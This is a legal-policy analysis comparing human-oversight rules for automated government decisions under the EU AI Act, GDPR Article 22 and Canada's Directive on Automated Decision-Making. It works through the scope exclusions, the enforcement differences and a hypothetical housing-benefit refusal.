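| Employment | Recruiting, promoting, dismissing and monitoring staff | A ranking of applicants for a civil service post |
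| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance | A search of camera footage for a face |

The employment entry covers every employer, so a ministry hiring clerks has the same duties as a bank hiring clerks. The benefits entry covers only public authorities and those acting for them. A recital lists housing assistance and help after losing a job among the essential benefits, so the entry covers the housing claimant and would probably cover the Austrian employment service's system for grouping job seekers if anyone revived it.

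A system in one of these areas may not count as high-risk, for example if it does only narrow preparatory work. The Act does not cover national security at all.

### Builders and users

The Act divides oversight duties between the provider and the deployer. If the housing agency bought its software, the vendor would be responsible for what the official can see and do in it, and the agency would be responsible for whom it assigns to that role.

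An agency can also become a provider unintentionally. If an agency bought a general-purpose assistant for drafting letters and began using it to propose refusals, it would change the system's purpose to a high-risk one and take on the provider's duties under Article 25. The 2026 amendments require the original developer to help by sharing documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and by giving access for testing. The developer owes no such help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The agency would then have to explain the system's limits to its officials without the developer's documentation.

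### What the system must let officials do

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to ensure that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider can build controls into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. These measures must give the people assigned to oversight five abilities.

Officials must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies. In the housing case, the vendor would need to warn the agency that tax records can lag months behind a change of job. An official who knew this would have a reason to check any refusal based on an income mismatch. Monitoring could also help officials find problems they couldn't see in any single file. If refusals doubled in a town where a factory had just closed, old income data would be a more likely cause than a rise in fraud.

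Officials must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations. This is an odd requirement for a designer, because awareness is a state of mind. A vendor could print a warning beside every recommendation, or hide the recommendation until the official has entered her own view. Article 14 doesn't specify which method to use, and finding out whether either works requires experiments on reviewers.

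Officials must be able to interpret the output correctly. A fraud score of 80 might mean an 80% chance of fraud, or that the claim looks riskier than 80% of the others. In the second case, if 2% of claims are fraudulent and all of them fall in the riskiest fifth, nine out of ten claims in that fifth are honest. The duty takes account of the interpretation tools "available", so it doesn't clearly oblige a provider to choose a model that is easy to explain.

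The fourth ability is closest to what most people mean by human review. In any particular situation, officials must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Suppose an agency assigned oversight to a clerk who could confirm a refusal with one click but needed a manager's password to grant the claim. That design would be hard to defend. If the clerk could grant the claim freely but confirmed every refusal without reading it, her behavior would not show a fault in the design.

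Finally, they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar. A safe state is harder to define for a welfare office than for a factory machine, because stopping the software could freeze every claim and leave people without rent money until it restarted. A better design would continue existing payments and send new claims to officials.

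The provider has to enable these five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. Anyone who complains that the controls are too weak will therefore be arguing about how much control is enough. Article 14 doesn't seem to require that one person hold all five abilities, so an agency could let clerks override individual results but let only a director stop the system.

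### What the agency must give its staff

The European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the deployer's duties, requires the agency to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This goes further than the impact-level requirements in Canada's directive, which cover training but don't mention support. An agency that trained its clerks well but told them never to depart from the software's proposal would not meet the authority requirement.

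"Support" is the vaguest of the four. A clerk with a minute for each file could reasonably say she lacks it. But Article 26 also leaves the agency free to organize its own resources, and it sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload. Canada's requirements don't set these limits either.

Several other duties could help the housing claimant before an official reads her file. If the agency controls the system's input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. She could argue that last year's income is irrelevant to whether she can pay this month's rent. The agency must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

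It must report serious incidents to the same authority immediately. Under the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, serious incidents include breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. A run of discriminatory refusals could therefore oblige an agency to report itself to an outside body. The police can withhold sensitive operational data from these reports.

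The Act has weaker rules on recording what the official did. A high-risk system must log events automatically, and the agency must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The logs might already be deleted if the claimant finds a lawyer after that. Article 26 does not specifically require a note of whether the official agreed with the system or why she overrode it. Canada proposed requiring such a note in 2024.

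She would at least know that an AI system had been involved, because deployers must inform people when a listed system makes or helps make a decision about them. For police systems, the notice rules of the Law Enforcement Directive apply instead.

### Two people for a face match

The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The stricter rule doesn't cover a passport gate that only verifies a traveller's identity by comparing her with her own passport.

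Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the required competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each checker wrongly accepts one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, only one false match in a hundred gets past both. But if the second checker can see that the first has approved the match, or if both see the system's confidence score, they are likely to make the same mistakes and the second check adds little. The checks may also be less separate because a recital allows one of the two checkers to be the person operating the system.

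Article 12 also requires the logs of remote biometric identification systems to identify the people who verified the results, which is the Act's clearest requirement for recording the human role.

The two-person rule doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. This is a large exception, because it covers the areas in which governments have most reason to use such systems and in which a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. A police force can't exempt itself, because the exception has to come from a law, but a government can ask its legislature to let police use a single checker.

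There is a reasonable case for some flexibility, because an officer looking for a missing child in a crowded station may have only seconds to act on a match. But someone searching last week's camera footage can wait for a colleague, so a law that lifted the rule in both situations would be hard to justify by urgency.

Article 26(10) further limits searches of recorded footage, whether or not the two-person rule applies. Police need authorization to use biometric identification in a targeted search for a suspect or a convicted person. It must come from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review, and police must request it in advance or within 48 hours. They don't need authorization to first identify a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system at once and delete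 the personal data linked to the search. They must also document each use in the police file, and they may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on anyone based solely on the system's output.

### Must a person decide each case?

Suppose the housing agency's software sends refusals without anyone reading the claimants' files. One trained supervisor watches a dashboard of the day's results, understands the system's limits, and can reverse any refusal or halt the whole run. The wording of Article 14 suggests that this arrangement can be lawful, though many readers would expect otherwise.

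Article 14 concerns what people can do and does not require them to do it in every case. The rule on notice covers systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions", so the legislature evidently expected some high-risk systems to decide by themselves. Two other rules, the two-person check and the ban on decisions based solely on matches from recorded footage, explicitly require a person's involvement in each case. Neither would have been necessary if Article 14 already required a human decision.

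There is a serious argument, though, that effective oversight of this system might require someone to look at the file before a refusal goes out. Oversight must be effective and match the risk. A dashboard can't show that a claimant lost her job in the spring, and she could lose her home without the benefit. A court could accept this argument for a particular system, but it would be ruling on how much oversight that system needs, and a low-risk or highly accurate one might need less.

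A duty to review each case can also come from the vendor's instructions for use, which deployers must follow. If the instructions require an official to check the income figure before every refusal, the agency has to do it. This would protect the claimant, but only because the vendor chose to include the check. The vendor could remove the check from later instructions if it could still show that oversight was effective. An agency that builds its own system writes the instructions itself.

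The Act requires that people be able to oversee the system and that the agency assign people to do so. It requires a human check of each result only for certain biometric uses or where the provider's instructions call for one. Oversight by the supervisor with the dashboard would not make the refusals lawful under the GDPR. The Act does not change the GDPR, so the agency would still need a law that authorizes the automated decision under Article 22.

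### The assessment before first use

The European Commission's *Article 27* requires a public body to assess how a listed system may affect fundamental rights before first using it. The duty also covers private bodies that provide public services, and the European Commission's *Recital 96* lists healthcare, education and housing as examples. The duty does not apply to systems used in critical infrastructure.

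The agency must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected and what specific harm they might suffer. It must also explain how it will implement human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form and updates the information if circumstances change.

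Describing its oversight in writing could help an agency notice a weak arrangement, such as one clerk being expected to check two thousand refusals a day. But the assessment produces no score, unlike Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and no result automatically requires a human decision. The agency must notify the authority but doesn't need its approval. It may also rely on earlier assessments of similar cases, including the provider's, which saves work but makes it easier to overlook how a particular office handles its claims.

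The 2026 amendments let agencies refer to or reuse parts of the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR already requires. This is sensible where the two assessments overlap, but an office that copied its entire old assessment might never consider whether its officials have time to disagree with the software.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, an article in the *European Journal of Law and Technology*, argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so a public authority may carry out a stricter assessment or decide not to use AI, and a vendor can't challenge either choice under EU internal market or fundamental rights law. The article contrasts this with the rules for providers, which are the same throughout the EU so that vendors can sell their systems in every member state. If the argument is right, a city could decide not to launch any system that gives clerks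 less than ten minutes to review each refusal, but a member state couldn't add its own design requirements to Article 14.

### An explanation afterwards

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of a listed system, again except in critical infrastructure. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

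Article 86 fills a gap in the GDPR, whose right to information about a decision's logic depends on Article 22. Under Article 86, the housing agency would have to explain how its software contributed to the refusal even though an official confirmed it. The explanation should also cover the income figure, which was surely a main element of the decision.

The right doesn't include a fresh decision or a meeting with an official, and she would need the ordinary appeal procedure for either. EU or national law can restrict the right. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a person subject to a solely automated decision would normally rely on the GDPR.

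### Penalties for public bodies

A private deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. For public authorities, Article 99(8) lets each member state decide to what extent fines apply, so one country could fine its welfare office for assigning untrained staff to oversee AI while another exempts every public body. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine the EU's own institutions up to €750,000 for breaching these rules.

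A fine on a public agency comes out of the budget of the agency that broke the rule, and it creates an official finding that a minister must answer for. Both effects weaken governments' argument for exempting agencies from fines, which is that fining a welfare office moves public money from one account to another and may leave less for the clerks who read the files.

Market surveillance authorities can still restrict an exempt agency's system or take it out of use. They can also demand documents and order corrections, and people can complain to them under Article 85. For police, migration and court systems, member states must give the market surveillance role to their data protection authority or to a body with the same guarantees of independence. For other public services, member states have more freedom to choose the authority.

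The AI Act sets maximum fines for breaching certain duties, but not those in Articles 27 and 86. Member states have to set the penalties for breaching these two articles.

Under the original Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality agencies, could demand documents directly from a government agency. Since the 2026 amendments, they must ask the market surveillance authority instead, unless another law gives them direct powers. The authority must obtain the documents from the government agency if necessary and respond without undue delay.

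### The delay to December 2027

The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties for the listed uses would have begun. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and the duties for AI in products apply from 2 August 2028.

Agencies with older systems have more time to comply. If a system was in service before the start date, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that launched its housing software in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before Articles 14 and 26 applied. The grace period applies to the model of the system rather than to each installation, so a city that installed the same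 unchanged product in 2029 would also have until August 2030. This gives vendors and agencies a reason to launch before December 2027 and to delay redesigns, including ones that would make oversight easier.

The EU said it delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. According to the omnibus, applying the duties anyway would have raised costs too much. The European Commission first proposed linking the start dates to the availability of standards or other support, but the final law uses fixed dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension.

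The reasons for the delay are stronger for providers than for deployers. A vendor may struggle to design an override function without knowing what a regulator will accept. But an agency needs no European standard to choose a competent official and give her authority to disagree, or to tell a claimant that it uses AI. The EU could have kept the original date for these duties and postponed only the technical ones. Some staff training does have to wait until the vendor has described the system's limits, but that doesn't explain why claimants should wait until December 2027 for a notice.

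For now, the Act's only general rule on staff knowledge is Article 4, on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025. It originally required organizations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The omnibus weakened this to a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Once Article 26 applies, it will still require the people who oversee high-risk systems to have competence and training.

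The right to an explanation, in Article 86, has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 14, 26 and 27, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify the listed uses as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An agency asked for an explanation today would probably argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. The claimant could reply that the legislature did not postpone Article 86 along with those sections. The agency seems to have the better argument, though no court has settled the point.

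### Guidelines and the technical standard

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations, to write standards for high-risk systems, including one on human oversight. A provider that follows a standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The EU still cited the delay in preparing these standards when it passed the omnibus in July 2026.

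Part of the difficulty is that there is no agreed way to measure good oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, when an overseer recognizes automation bias, or when she understands a system's limits well enough. An inspector can easily check that a stop button works, but testing whether a clerk would notice an out-of-date income figure would require showing her such errors and seeing how she responds.

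National regulators have started to issue guidance in the absence of a harmonized standard. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has written a guideline for applying Article 14, based on the Act's June 2024 text. It can help a Spanish agency prepare, but following it doesn't create the presumption of conformity that a harmonized standard would.

The Commission's guidance is also behind schedule. Its guidelines on which systems are high-risk were due in February 2026, and the law firm Paul, Weiss reported in July that they had appeared in draft. The Commission also has to write guidelines on Article 14. The omnibus added Article 26 to this task, with particular attention to the needs of local public authorities, but set no deadline for the guidelines. They could be more useful to the official reviewing housing claims than the technical standard, which is written for providers and can describe the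 screen she works on. In the guidelines on Article 26, the Commission could explain whether "necessary support" includes enough time to telephone the claimant.

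## Which government decisions fall outside these rules?

Most military and national-security decisions fall outside all three regimes. Canada's directive also leaves out the federal tax agency, many systems from before April 2020 and programs that only apply rules written in law. The AI Act leaves out much rule-based software and some systems that only do preparatory work for a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR covers technology of any kind or age, but it doesn't apply to a decision if the agency gives a person real influence over the result. Of the three versions of a welfare system compared below, the one that uses a fixed formula to reclaim money from claimants falls outside the most rules.

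### Security and defence

Canada's directive excludes national security systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2021 text stated this in the section on scope. The 2023 text omits it, so readers have to look in the Policy on Service and Digital, the broader policy to which the directive belongs. The Government of Canada's scope guide describes these systems as a broad category with varying levels of risk, and says the government's approach to them is still evolving. It advises departments to follow as much of the directive as they can without compromising national security. Some could even publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), since the questionnaire avoids sensitive information. But a department that ignored this advice and let software make a security decision alone would not breach the directive.

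The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, the type of body using the system makes no difference, so the exemption also covers a private contractor working for a defence ministry. The Act doesn't apply if an intelligence service uses a program to search camera footage for a foreign agent. But because the exemption requires exclusive use, the Act does apply if the police use the same program to look for shoplifters.

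The GDPR doesn't cover activities outside the scope of EU law, and its preamble gives national security as an example. For decisions that the GDPR does cover, Article 23 allows EU or national legislation to restrict individual rights, including those under Article 22, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of fundamental rights. The permitted aims include defence, public security, taxation, public health and social security. A legislature could therefore try to restrict the housing claimant's rights under Article 22 to protect the benefits budget. It would struggle to show that the restriction was necessary, because Article 22 already allows legislatures to authorize automated refusals with safeguards.

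The EU has its exclusions largely because its treaties leave national security to each member state. Canada's exclusions are meant to protect secrecy. For example, the scope guide notes that a department might not follow a transparency requirement that would disclose sensitive information.

### Institutions

The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA), which collects federal taxes and pays benefits such as the Canada Child Benefit, is outside the directive because Parliament gave it control over much of its own administration. The directive would not apply if CRA software wrongly stopped a parent's child benefit, although a federal department using the same software would need an AIA. Invest in Canada Hub, which promotes foreign investment, is also excluded by its own Act.

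Canada's rules don't cover the Canadian Armed Forces because the Forces don't meet the legal definition of a department. The Department of National Defence does, so a soldier's protection may depend on which of the two runs the software that assesses her.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text also excludes Agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. This exclusion is easier to defend because these officers scrutinize the government, and letting a committee of ministers set their procedures would give the government some control over that scrutiny. They can adopt the directive by agreement with the Secretariat, as can agencies and Crown corporations.

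Canadian federalism creates the largest institutional gap. The directive does not bind provinces or cities, which run most social assistance and much of the policing.

The AI Act leaves out much of the work of tax offices, though neither EU regulation exempts them by name. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, has no entry for assessing tax, and under a recital, systems for the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities don't count as law enforcement systems. A tax office that decided on benefits would still come under the entry for benefits. The Act also exempts foreign public authorities that use AI under agreements on police and judicial cooperation with the EU, if they offer adequate safeguards.

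### Old and unfinished systems

A Canadian system from before April 2020 stays outside the directive until the department modifies it significantly. The exemption has no end date, so a fraud model from 2018 could still be running outside the directive in 2040. This spares departments the cost of reworking old software, but it also gives them a reason not to improve old systems that need it.

The AI Act, by contrast, gives public bodies until 2 August 2030 to make their older systems comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept that deadline from the original Act but moved the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Systems that agencies launch between those two dates now count as older systems, so they also have until August 2030. AI components of the EU's large border and police databases, such as the Visa Information System,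 have until the end of 2030 if they were in service before August 2027.

The legislators said they did this to give providers enough time and to let them keep selling an unchanged model without new certification. The GDPR, by contrast, has applied to both old and new systems since May 2018.

Canada and the EU also exclude systems still in development. The Government of Canada says it doesn't want to burden researchers or discourage experiments. But Canada's directive covers pilots that affect real clients, and the AI Act's exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, so an agency can't use either exclusion to exempt a live service by calling it an experiment.

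### Fixed rules

Canada's directive covers even simple software if it replaces or assists someone's judgement. Under the scope guide, the directive does not apply to a program that sorts applications by age and province, as legislation requires. It does apply to a program that sorts them by complexity using criteria the machine has defined, and to one that follows rules officials wrote from their own experience.

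Under the AI Act's definition, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. A recital excludes systems that only execute rules defined solely by people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) state that a system must be an AI system before it can be high-risk, so software that doesn't meet the definition is exempt from the oversight duties, however serious its effects.

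Not all rule-based software falls outside the Act. The 2026 amendments added a list of AI technologies that includes "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems". An expert system that reasons from encoded knowledge to a conclusion nobody wrote out in advance may therefore qualify as AI, while a spreadsheet formula doesn't.

The argument for both exclusions is that a reviewer can add little when the rule is clear. But designers often have to interpret a rule before they can code it, as they did with the Dutch student grants, and even a clear rule gives the wrong result if the facts are wrong. Canada's guide addresses part of this problem by covering software that matches data from several sources and presents the result to an officer.

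### Preparatory work

Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also meet one of four conditions. These are given here with examples from a welfare office:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming letters by subject.
- It improves the result of completed human work, such as the wording of a letter that an official has drafted.
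- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the official's assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating a claimant's documents.

A system that profiles people, such as one that gives claimants a fraud score, can't use this exemption.

The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. It must document its reasoning, show it to national authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments kept the registration duty, but the entry no longer includes a short summary of the provider's grounds or the member states where the system is available. The public can still see which condition a provider relies on, but no longer why the provider thinks it applies.

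The amending law presents this as a proportionate saving for systems that pose little risk. The European Disability Forum, whose objections appear in EPR's *European Parliament adopts AI Act Simplification Position*, welcomed keeping the register because it makes it harder for companies to exempt themselves quietly, but regretted the loss of detail. The loss matters most where a provider has interpreted a condition too broadly, since outsiders can't easily challenge reasoning that only the authorities can read. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section of the database that the public can't see.

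The European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying AI systems as high-risk on 19 May 2026 (Agence Europe, *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that, under the draft, human involvement doesn't affect a system's classification because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Another firm, Freshfields, concludes from the draft's examples that AI is high-risk where it materially influences decisions about people, including decisions about access to benefits.

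Canada's directive has no comparable exemption for preparatory work, only for clerical tasks such as checking that a form is complete. The directive covers a program that summarizes a claimant's file for the official who decides her eligibility. Under the AI Act, the program's provider could argue that it is exempt because it only prepares the assessment, unless it also profiles the claimant.

### One agency, three versions

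Suppose the housing agency existed both as a Canadian federal department and as an agency in an EU country, and launched a new system in 2028. The exclusions for security, for certain institutions and for older systems would not apply. The system could take three forms. In the first, it uses a fixed formula to compare what a claimant received with what the regulations allowed, and automatically sends a demand for the difference. In the second, a model trained on past cases gives each claim a fraud score, and a clerk decides. In the third, a trained model refuses claims with no official involved.

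| | Canada's directive | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula demands repayment | Outside, if the law supplies every rule | Covered; needs an authorizing law | Probably outside, because people wrote every rule |
| Fraud score goes to a clerk | Covered; a person must decide at Levels III and IV | Outside if the clerk has real influence | High-risk if it helps judge eligibility |
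| Model refuses automatically | Covered; allowed only at Levels I and II | Covered; needs an authorizing law | High-risk; oversight required, but not of each refusal |

The formula falls outside most of these rules, although it can put someone in debt. If a clerk properly checked each demand for payment, the formula would fall outside all three regimes. The agency couldn't then freely drop the checks, because Article 22 would apply again.

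A small change in the formula can change whether the Canadian directive applies. Suppose a benefit is for people earning under €900 a month, and a claimant earned €3,000 a month from January to April and nothing for the rest of the year. If the program divided her annual income of €12,000 by twelve, it would record €1,000 for every month. It would then issue a demand for repayment of the benefit for the eight months in which she had no income. The directive would cover this program if the agency had chosen to average incomes, since that is a judgement about how to estimate them. If the regulations prescribed averaging, the directive would not cover the program, even though the demand would be the same. The AI Act would probably not apply in either case, because people wrote the rule.

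The fraud score is harder to classify than the table suggests. Canada's guide lists fraud estimates and scores shown to an officer among the systems it covers. The AI Act is less clear. A system that profiles people can't be exempted if its use is listed in Annex III, but a vendor might argue that its score isn't covered by that list because it only selects claims for investigation and doesn't evaluate eligibility. That argument would be weak if the clerk used the score to grant or refuse the claim.

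The automatic refusal escapes none of the regimes, but this doesn't guarantee that a person sees the claim before the refusal goes out.

### The most coercive decisions

The exclusions cover some of the state's most forceful powers. An intelligence service can put people on a watch list that stops them from travelling, and a tax agency can seize money from their bank accounts. People in these cases may be less likely to find an error than benefit claimants are, particularly if the evidence is secret. Protecting people when they apply for a housing supplement but not in these cases seems backwards.

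This objection is stronger for intelligence and defence than for policing and borders. The Law Enforcement Directive has a separate rule on automated decisions by European police, and the AI Act treats many police and migration systems as high-risk, although national law can lift the two-person check on face matches. Canada's directive covers its border agency, which has published an assessment. The exclusions can also change. In 2023, Canada extended its directive to decisions about the government's own staff, as the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation* had proposed.

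Whether a system is treated as a national security matter depends largely on who decides. The CJEU has held that a member state can't escape EU law merely by claiming that a measure protects national security, so a court can examine the claim. Canada's scope guide leaves case-by-case evaluations to departments, which have an interest in the outcome.

Departments have good reason to keep the workings of a watch list secret, since the people on it could learn to avoid detection, but secrecy is a poor reason to omit human review. An official with a security clearance could examine the file, correct a mistaken identity and record why, without telling anyone outside the service. Canada's guide already advises departments to follow every requirement except those that would harm national security. The government could make that advice binding and limit the exception to the rules on publication.

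## Does it matter whether the rule is executive policy or statute?

The difference matters most when an agency breaks the rule. A statute can let the claimant complain to a regulator, sue and recover damages, while a policy like Canada's directive mainly lets ministers discipline their own officials. A statute is also slower to weaken, though it doesn't guarantee that a protection will last. The United States replaced its main policy on government AI ten weeks after the president ordered a revision, whereas Britain took more than four years to replace Article 22. Policy also has advantages. Canada's directive has covered systems that only assist officials since 2019, while Article 22 still doesn't cover them if the official has real influence.

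| | Canada's directive | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | The Treasury Board | The European Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission |
| How fast and how visibly? | Within months, after whatever consultation the government chooses to hold | Over years, with public debates and votes |
| Who can waive it for an agency? | A review board inside the government | Nobody, though a law can authorize automated decisions |
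| Who can enforce it? | The Treasury Board, and courts only indirectly | The person affected, data protection authorities and courts |

### An instruction to departments

The directive's authority comes from section 7 of the Financial Administration Act, which lets the Treasury Board act for the government on general administrative policy. Parliament gave ministers the power to make such rules but never voted on this one, and the Treasury Board can amend or withdraw it without a bill. The Chief Information Officer of Canada, the senior official for government technology, announced the 2023 amendments in a published message to department heads and their information officers. No minister had to defend the changes in a parliamentary debate before they took effect.

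The penalties are internal too. Under the 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, a breach of the directive can lead to any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Treasury Board considers appropriate. A separate compliance framework lists consequences for institutions and individuals. The Act permits suspension and dismissal, so officials have reason to take the directive seriously. But disciplining an official wouldn't cover the housing claimant's rent, and the Secretariat had disciplined nobody under the directive by the third review.

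She also can't start the process herself. *To Err is Human, to Audit Divine* (Karanicolas, 2019) criticized the directive in its first weeks for giving affected people no formal complaint procedure, and the 2023 text didn't add one.

### Who can grant an exception?

A department that can't meet one of the directive's requirements can ask for an exception. Under the Government of Canada's scope guide, the department must name the requirement and explain why it can't comply. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the project and the department's chief information officer approve the request, which then goes by email to the Government of Canada Enterprise Architecture Review Board. The board normally examines whether departments' digital projects fit the government's technology standards.

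Some exceptions would do little harm, such as giving a department six more months to add a notice to an old telephone service. But the guide doesn't exclude any requirement from the procedure, so a department could also ask to be excused from having a person make the final decision at Level III. The guide sets no test for granting a request, and it doesn't require the board to consult the people affected or publish the result. The housing claimant could read in the department's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) that an official decides every case and not know that the board had excused the department from this requirement.

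The Treasury Board's role at Level IV raises a similar problem. Its ministers must approve the systems with the most serious effects before launch. They also wrote the rules for those systems, can change those rules, and decide what happens to a department that breaks them. Requiring their approval makes it harder for ministers to claim they knew nothing about a harmful system, but a government that wants a harsh policy would be approving its own software to carry it out.

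### What can a refused claimant argue?

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat itself accepts in its *2026 Review of the Privacy Act* (2026) that the directive "is not law". The standard reference on the consequences is Scassa's critique of the directive, *Administrative Law and the Governance of Automated Decision Making* (2021). Cofone (2026), in *Privacy Act Reform for the Age of AI*, cites Scassa to support the view that the directive creates no individual rights and has no independent legal consequence. A claimant who proved that a department had skipped its Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) would therefore not win for that reason alone.

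Canadian courts have long treated internal rules this way. In *Martineau v. Matsqui Institution* (1977), prison inmates complained that a disciplinary hearing hadn't followed the prison commissioner's directives. The Supreme Court held that the directives were administrative instructions and not law. Two years later, in a second case Martineau brought, the Court held that the disciplinary board still had a duty to act fairly, which courts could enforce. The duty came from the common law, so it didn't depend on the directives.

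A policy can still help a claimant through this general duty of fairness. In *Agraira* (2013), the Supreme Court accepted that published ministerial guidelines had created a "legitimate expectation" that the government would follow the procedure they described. The government's promise must be clear, unambiguous and unqualified, and it can concern only the procedure, not the result.

Suppose the department rated its housing software Level III, published the rating, and then let the software refuse a claim by itself. The directive clearly states that a person must make the final decision, so the claimant would have a good argument that the department broke a procedural promise. The government could reply that the directive is an instruction to civil servants rather than a promise to the public. That reply is weaker where the department has published an assessment describing the official's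 role. If the claimant won, the court would normally send her claim back for an official to decide, and the official could still refuse it.

At Level II, the same argument would not get her a human decision, because the directive does not require one. She could still complain if the refusal came without the individual explanation that Level II requires.

She could also use the directive to challenge the refusal itself. In *Baker* (1999), the Supreme Court treated an officer's departure from immigration guidelines as a strong sign that his decision was unreasonable, although the guidelines didn't bind him. The directive requires departments to check that their data are accurate and up to date. If a department relied on a tax record that still showed a job she had lost in the spring, it would have to explain why this was reasonable.

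Other arguments don't depend on the directive. If a statute gives an official discretion, the official can't give it up by always following a fixed rule. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues that the algorithm itself has no discretion, and that the danger comes from how automation changes the relationships between the people who traditionally share in a decision. The housing official might have legal power to waive the income limit in a hardship case but never use it because the screen offers only "confirm". This argument would still apply if the directive were repealed, but the argument from legitimate expectations would not.

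### Winning without learning what the software did

All these arguments require evidence about the software's role, which applicants often can't obtain, as Karas (2026) notes in *AI and accountability*.

In *Mehrara* (2024), an officer used Chinook, the immigration department's spreadsheet tool, to refuse study permit and visa applications. According to Administrative Law Matters, one part of the tool sorted the applicants' information into columns, and another supplied ready-made reasons for refusal that the officer could adapt. The applicants asked for the officer's working notes, the risk indicators and the spreadsheet. Justice Battista held that the government didn't have to produce any of them. A court reviews the reasons an officer gave rather than the thinking shown in her working notes. The spreadsheet mostly reorganized information from the main file, which recorded no risk indicator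 for these applicants.

The Federal Court still set the refusals aside as unreasonable, because the officer's reasons conflicted with detailed evidence in the applications. The applicants therefore won without learning what the software had contributed. An applicant whose officer wrote better reasons would not learn this either, and would probably lose. Justice Battista also warned that systematically deleting what Chinook produced could cause the government trouble in a later case. Administrative Law Matters concludes that people who want to know how the government uses technology should rely on access-to-information requests and campaign for new legislation.

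### What a right under the GDPR adds

A person can rely on the GDPR in a national court without waiting for a minister to adopt it or a parliament to copy it into national law. If the European housing agency sent a solely automated refusal without an authorizing law, the claimant could use three remedies, together or separately:

- **A complaint.** Under Article 77 she can complain to the data protection authority, which must investigate as far as appropriate. It can order the agency to comply or ban the processing, as Austria's authority did with the employment service's profiling system.
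- **A lawsuit.** Article 79 lets her take the agency to court directly, and Article 78 lets her challenge the authority if it rejects or ignores her complaint.
- **Compensation.** Article 82 covers both financial loss and other harm, such as distress.

In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a person seeking damages under the GDPR must show that a breach caused them harm, but that the harm need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. The claimant could seek her moving costs if she lost the flat because of the refusal, but she would have nothing to claim for a two-day delay she never noticed.

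Canada's federal law gives her much less recourse. The Privacy Act of 1983 governs personal information held by federal institutions. She can complain under it to the Privacy Commissioner, but the Commissioner can only make recommendations. The Act lets her go to the Federal Court if an institution refuses her access to her information, but not for most other breaches.

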